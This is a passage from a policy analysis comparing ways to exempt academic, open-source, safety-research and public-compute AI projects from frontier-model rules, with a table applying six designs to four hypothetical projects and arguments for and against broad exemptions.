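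The government or the company that owns the model would choose the researchers. Of the six designs, this one gives outsiders the best access to the most capable models, but it does nothing for people who want to publish weights. A company that controls admissions could exclude its critics, and a competitor might send in an employee with a part-time university post to learn how the model works. Background checks can also exclude many academics. The Census Bureau generally requires researchers to have lived in the United States for three of the past five years, a rule that would keep out most newly arrived doctoral students.

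Public computing centres would give small groups both machines and permission to use them. New York exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared computing centre for the state's universities, and the State Senate text does not limit the exemption to academic research. California paired its frontier rules with plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, which *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) lists first among the bill's subjects. In a federal version, a committee would approve projects and the computing centre would record what each project ran.

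Such a committee would have to turn away many applicants. At the speeds assumed earlier, a public cluster of 5,000 H100 chips would need about two months for a run of 10^25 operations, so it could complete only six a year even if it did nothing else. Well-known universities would probably get most of the places. Companies could seek access through academic partners, so the committee would need to know who would own the finished model. It would also have to decide whether a project could publish its weights, because a model trained safely on a public machine could still be unsafe to release.

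### Four projects under the six designs

The table applies exemptions to four projects. A university group fine-tunes a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A non-profit publishes the weights, data and code of a model trained with 10^24 operations. A company publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. A safety team at another non-profit fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model to deceive people. The table treats an exemption as covering every prohibition in a bill, including any ban on particular model traits.

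| Design | University fine-tuning | Fully open model, 10^24 | Company's open weights, 3 × 10^25 | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor at 10^25 | Exempt only if the law leaves out Meta's compute | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Moving line | Exempt, because the model dates from 2024 | Exempt | Depends on test results | Exempt, because the model is small |
| University exemption | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
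| Safety-research exemption | Exempt only if it is a safety project | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Secure facility | Exempt if approved, but the weights stay inside | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if approved |
| Public computing | Exempt if approved | Exempt if approval covers release | Unlikely to qualify | Exempt if approved |

The non-profit's fully open model is probably the less dangerous of the two releases, yet neither the university exemption nor the safety-research exemption covers it. The company's release is the hardest case. It would be exempt under a floor of 10^26 but not under one of 10^25, and applying the moving line would require judging its abilities.

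A fixed floor of 10^25 operations could exempt the other three projects if the law counted only the new compute that a modifier adds. Nobody would have to judge the modifier's institution or motive. But someone who fine-tuned a very large model for hacking would also be exempt, so the law would still need a way to stop specific dangerous modifications.

### No exemption or a broad one

The strongest argument against any exemption is that a single downloadable model could help someone cause a pandemic, no matter who trained it. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a law that exempted them might only postpone the danger. Thieves would also look for powerful model weights where security was weakest, and a university department is probably easier to break into than Anthropic.

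This argument depends on whether exempt projects can produce such a model, whether open labs would keep catching up during a pause, and whether the government could keep people from using foreign weights. Kimi K2.5 is evidence that a lab can match a former frontier model with less than 10^25 operations, though a high score on general tests does not show that a model could cause a catastrophe. There is no comparable evidence for a student's run of 10^21 operations. Even the MIRI draft treaty leaves most training below 10^22 operations alone, so it too has a compute floor and differs from other proposals over where to put it.

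The strongest argument for a broad exemption is that most open and academic projects are far from the frontier and could not survive a permit system designed for OpenAI. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a phone model that works offline. Such people have no compliance staff. Many safety researchers also depend on open models. If people could still download comparable foreign models, refusing an exemption would sacrifice this work for little gain in safety.

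The argument for exemptions holds only if exempt models stay well short of dangerous abilities and foreign substitutes remain available. The case for protecting safety research also requires that findings from exempt models hold for frontier models. The argument is very strong for the cassava model and fairly strong for a fully open model trained with 10^24 operations. It is much weaker for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models. The benefits of small projects are not a good reason to exempt the largest ones.

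A broad exemption for "open source" would also have to define the term. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, separates open-weight releases from fully open ones. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An exemption based on that definition would cover none of them. But if publishing weights were enough to qualify, a company could escape the rules by posting a dangerous model online.
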